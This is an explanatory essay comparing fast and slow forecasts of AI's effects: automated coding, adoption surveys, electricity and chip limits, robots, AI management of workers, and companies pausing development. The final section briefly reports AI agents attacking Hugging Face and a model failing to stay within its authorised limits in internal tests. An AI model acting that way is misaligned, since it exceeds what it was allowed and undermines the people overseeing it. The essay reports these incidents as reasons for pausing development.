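Nobody has measured today's speed-up well. Anthropic's figure comes from asking its own staff, who may overestimate it. METR thought its own result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part in the study. Kokotajlo also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and from METR's time horizons. Both gave roughly the same date, which made him more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group admits that its members may have leaned towards their existing views.

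Anthropic's statements in 2026 suggest that AI is starting to build AI. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September the company said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that an AI system may soon be smart enough to develop its own successor. In May he put the chance of this happening without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%, according to The Decoder.

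AI can write most of the code without making the work much faster. If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's time and AI makes that part instantaneous, the other 60% remains, so the engineer works only 1.67 times as fast. For a 20-fold speed-up, AI would have to take over more than 95% of the whole job, including deciding what to build and checking that it works. The share of projects that Claude leads is therefore a better indicator of speed-up than the share of code it writes.

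Other forecasters expect a longer wait, but usually for a more difficult milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AI that beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The institute also says that recent test results suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. None of these is a forecast of when AI would control everyday life, because an AI that can automate coding still can't do physical work such as unloading a lorry.

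### Why it might take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" two weeks after *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly, but over decades. In a 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter of the same name, they say they expect these effects to be gradual even if AI's abilities continue to improve rapidly.

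They divide the process into four stages, which for a supermarket's bread orders might look like this:

1. Invention: researchers build a model that can forecast demand and write orders.
2. Products: a company turns the model into software that works with the shops' tills and stock records.
3. Adoption: managers learn how to use the software and when to overrule it.
4. Reorganisation: the chain changes its jobs, warehouses and contracts, and lawmakers decide who pays for mistakes.

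Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last two stages to take decades. American factories also took decades to adopt electricity. Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and didn't pass half until around 1919, according to the economist Paul David. Replacing a steam engine with one large motor brought little benefit. Owners gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory, but they often waited to do this until they needed a new building.

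A much better AI would not remove most of these delays, because they come from outside the AI. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that no AI, however capable, could do a medical researcher's job by itself unless people allowed it to run large experiments on patients. The investment firm Citadel Securities similarly argues that even if AI can improve itself, companies won't necessarily adopt it any faster (quoted in Offsetting Behaviour, *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement*, 2026).

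The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that strict "speed limits" constrain progress. A very capable agent might avoid some of the delays that electricity faced. A new employee can join a company without anyone rebuilding the office, and an AI that could read the same handbook and use the same software might do so too. Some physical delays also depend on how much people want to avoid them. Unmitigated Risk's *The Illusion of Constant Acceleration* gives the example of Ukraine, which built a drone industry very quickly because it was at war.

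Slow adoption across an economy also offers little protection against a single institution that already has power over people. Robodebt needed only one agency to change its procedure. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept a related exception, which is that an attacker can use AI to do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

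### How has 2026 gone for each view?

AI's test scores have risen much faster than companies' use of AI. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems. The scores below come from ARC Prize and QbitAI. The US figures come from the Census Bureau's business survey, as cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. The last two rows come from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*.

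| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| Best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| US firms using AI | about 18% (November 2025) | 22% (July 2026) |
| Large firms scaling up AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) |
| Firms reporting any effect on earnings | 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) |

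The second FrontierMath score is on a corrected set of problems. If American firms kept adopting AI at the same pace of half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly ten years for 80% of them to be using it. This is a rough guide, since adoption rarely follows a straight line. McKinsey counts firms as "large" if their revenue is above $1 billion. An agent that saves a company money may not noticeably affect its earnings for some time.

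Estimates of AI use depend heavily on how firms are counted. The census counts a firm as a user even if it uses AI only lightly, and a bakery with five staff counts as much as a bank with 50,000. The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* weighted firms by employment in late 2025 and put AI use at 11%, down a percentage point. But the survey then asked only about AI used to produce goods and services. The Census Bureau later asked about use in any part of the business, so comparing 11% with 22% would greatly exaggerate the growth.

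Surveys of individuals can also overstate how much people use AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes figures from their original essay showing that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Most American doctors reported using AI in 2024, but this included transcribing notes. Only 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

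Proponents of the fast view expect an automated coder within a few years, followed by a sharp acceleration in AI research and then in the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no such acceleration and told the AI Futures Project that 2027 would look much like 2025.

The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at about 70% to 90% of the speed in its scenario, *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario was less accurate about politics and security. China doesn't seem to have merged its main AI projects, leading American companies are less secure than the scenario predicted, and one survey shows no rise in how much the public thinks about AI. Kokotajlo has acknowledged a similar pattern in his 2021 forecasts, which were very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects.

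Narayanan and Kapoor did better on the economy. In May they could point to unemployment below 5%, ordinary growth, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes office work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" in which AI mostly speeds up the execution. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined well-known layoffs that companies or reporters had blamed on AI. Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. An investor was demanding cuts at Snap. Intuit's chief executive said none of its 3,000 job cuts had to do with AI.

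In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% said they had made large staff cuts because they expected AI to do the work, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. People can therefore lose their jobs before AI can do their work, and the political reaction Jedlička expects could also begin before then.

But some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI's abilities now look doubtful. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. A year later, in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, talking to AI increased donations three times as much as talking to professional canvassers did. This makes the prediction harder to defend but doesn't settle the matter, because giving part of a £1 bonus to charity goes only very mildly against one's interests.

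A calm economy in 2026 would fit both views, because the fast view also expects most of the upheaval later. If an automated coder arrives and most firms' use of AI still grows by only a few points a year, that will be strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

### Electricity and chips

AI also runs on physical machines, which need electricity. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used a little under 500 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, roughly 3% of the world's supply. The increase equals the output of more than 50 large nuclear reactors running continuously. The world can probably generate that much, but a lot of it has to reach the few places where data centres cluster.

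The IEA's report *Energy and AI* (2025) says that a data centre can be running in two to three years, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years in rich countries. Waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. The agency estimated that such problems could delay about a fifth of planned data centres.

Companies can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got its first data centre in Memphis running in 122 days, partly by bringing in gas turbines, though residents complained about the pollution. Chip production is harder to speed up. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and its first factory in Arizona took more than three years from groundbreaking to production. Memory is also scarce. The manufacturer SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already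 sold its entire output for 2026.

These shortages limit how many AI systems can work at once. They are more likely to delay the replacement of a large workforce than to stop a company or government from running one important system. They may also mean that the richest buyers get AI first, since they can outbid everyone else.

### Robots and driverless taxis

AI would also need robots to replace people's physical work. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024 and about 4.7 million in use at the end of that year. That is roughly one for every 770 workers in the world, and most are fixed arms or similar machines that repeat a few movements in a factory.

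Humanoid robots could in principle work in shops and kitchens designed for people, but very few exist. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025. If shipments doubled every year, manufacturers would have shipped about 3.3 million by the end of 2032. That would be just enough for each of the nearly 3 million Americans who stock shelves and fill orders to be given one, assuming no robots broke, no other country bought any, and each could do a person's job.

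Driverless taxis are further along, since they carry paying passengers every day. Waymo, the largest American operator, recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to correct how they behaved near school buses. Each new city requires more mapping, depots and permits. Faster AI research could improve the driving software everywhere at once, but somebody would still have to build and maintain the cars.

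### Managing people needs far fewer machines

Uber assigns work to more than 8 million drivers and couriers worldwide, more than 2,500 times the number of cars in Waymo's recall. The drivers brought their own cars and phones, so Uber didn't have to build robots to reach this scale. It can manage the drivers with software and the ability to withhold work or pay, whereas it would need millions of driverless vehicles to replace them.

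AI could manage people much more closely at little cost. Suppose a language model checked on each of about 160 million American workers every ten minutes of an eight-hour day, using 1,000 tokens each time. Over 250 working days, this would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ tokens, roughly a ninth of what outside developers would send through Google's models in a year at the October 2026 rate. At $1 per million tokens, it would cost $12 per worker per year, while a humanoid robot costs at least thousands of dollars.

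Most American firms in the OECD's survey already had some software for managing people. Much of it is simple, but a company that schedules its staff with one program can switch to a smarter one without rebuilding its warehouse. AI could therefore control much of people's work long before it could do that work itself, and slow progress in robotics would lengthen the time between the two.

Employers would still need workers while robots are scarce, so that is probably the best time to negotiate rules for AI managers.

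### Slowing down on purpose

People can also slow AI down, as many towns have done by opposing data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. Residents usually object to the noise, water use or electricity bills rather than to AI itself. Opposition doesn't always stop a project, though. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a data centre called Project Blue, but the developer went ahead with plans to build it outside the city limits.

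OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their own work in 2026. After its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of one kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause affecting its most capable models, and said it would end the pause only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

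The AI Futures Project leaves such pauses out of its forecasts because it assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A two-week pause would hardly change the forecasts. But if companies stopped for three months of every year, Kokotajlo's forecast of 21 months until an automated coder would become 28 months.

A company will find a longer pause hard to sustain while its competitors keep going. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate internationally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

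All of these pauses applied to developing, testing or releasing new models. They did not limit how employers, shops and governments used the models they already had.
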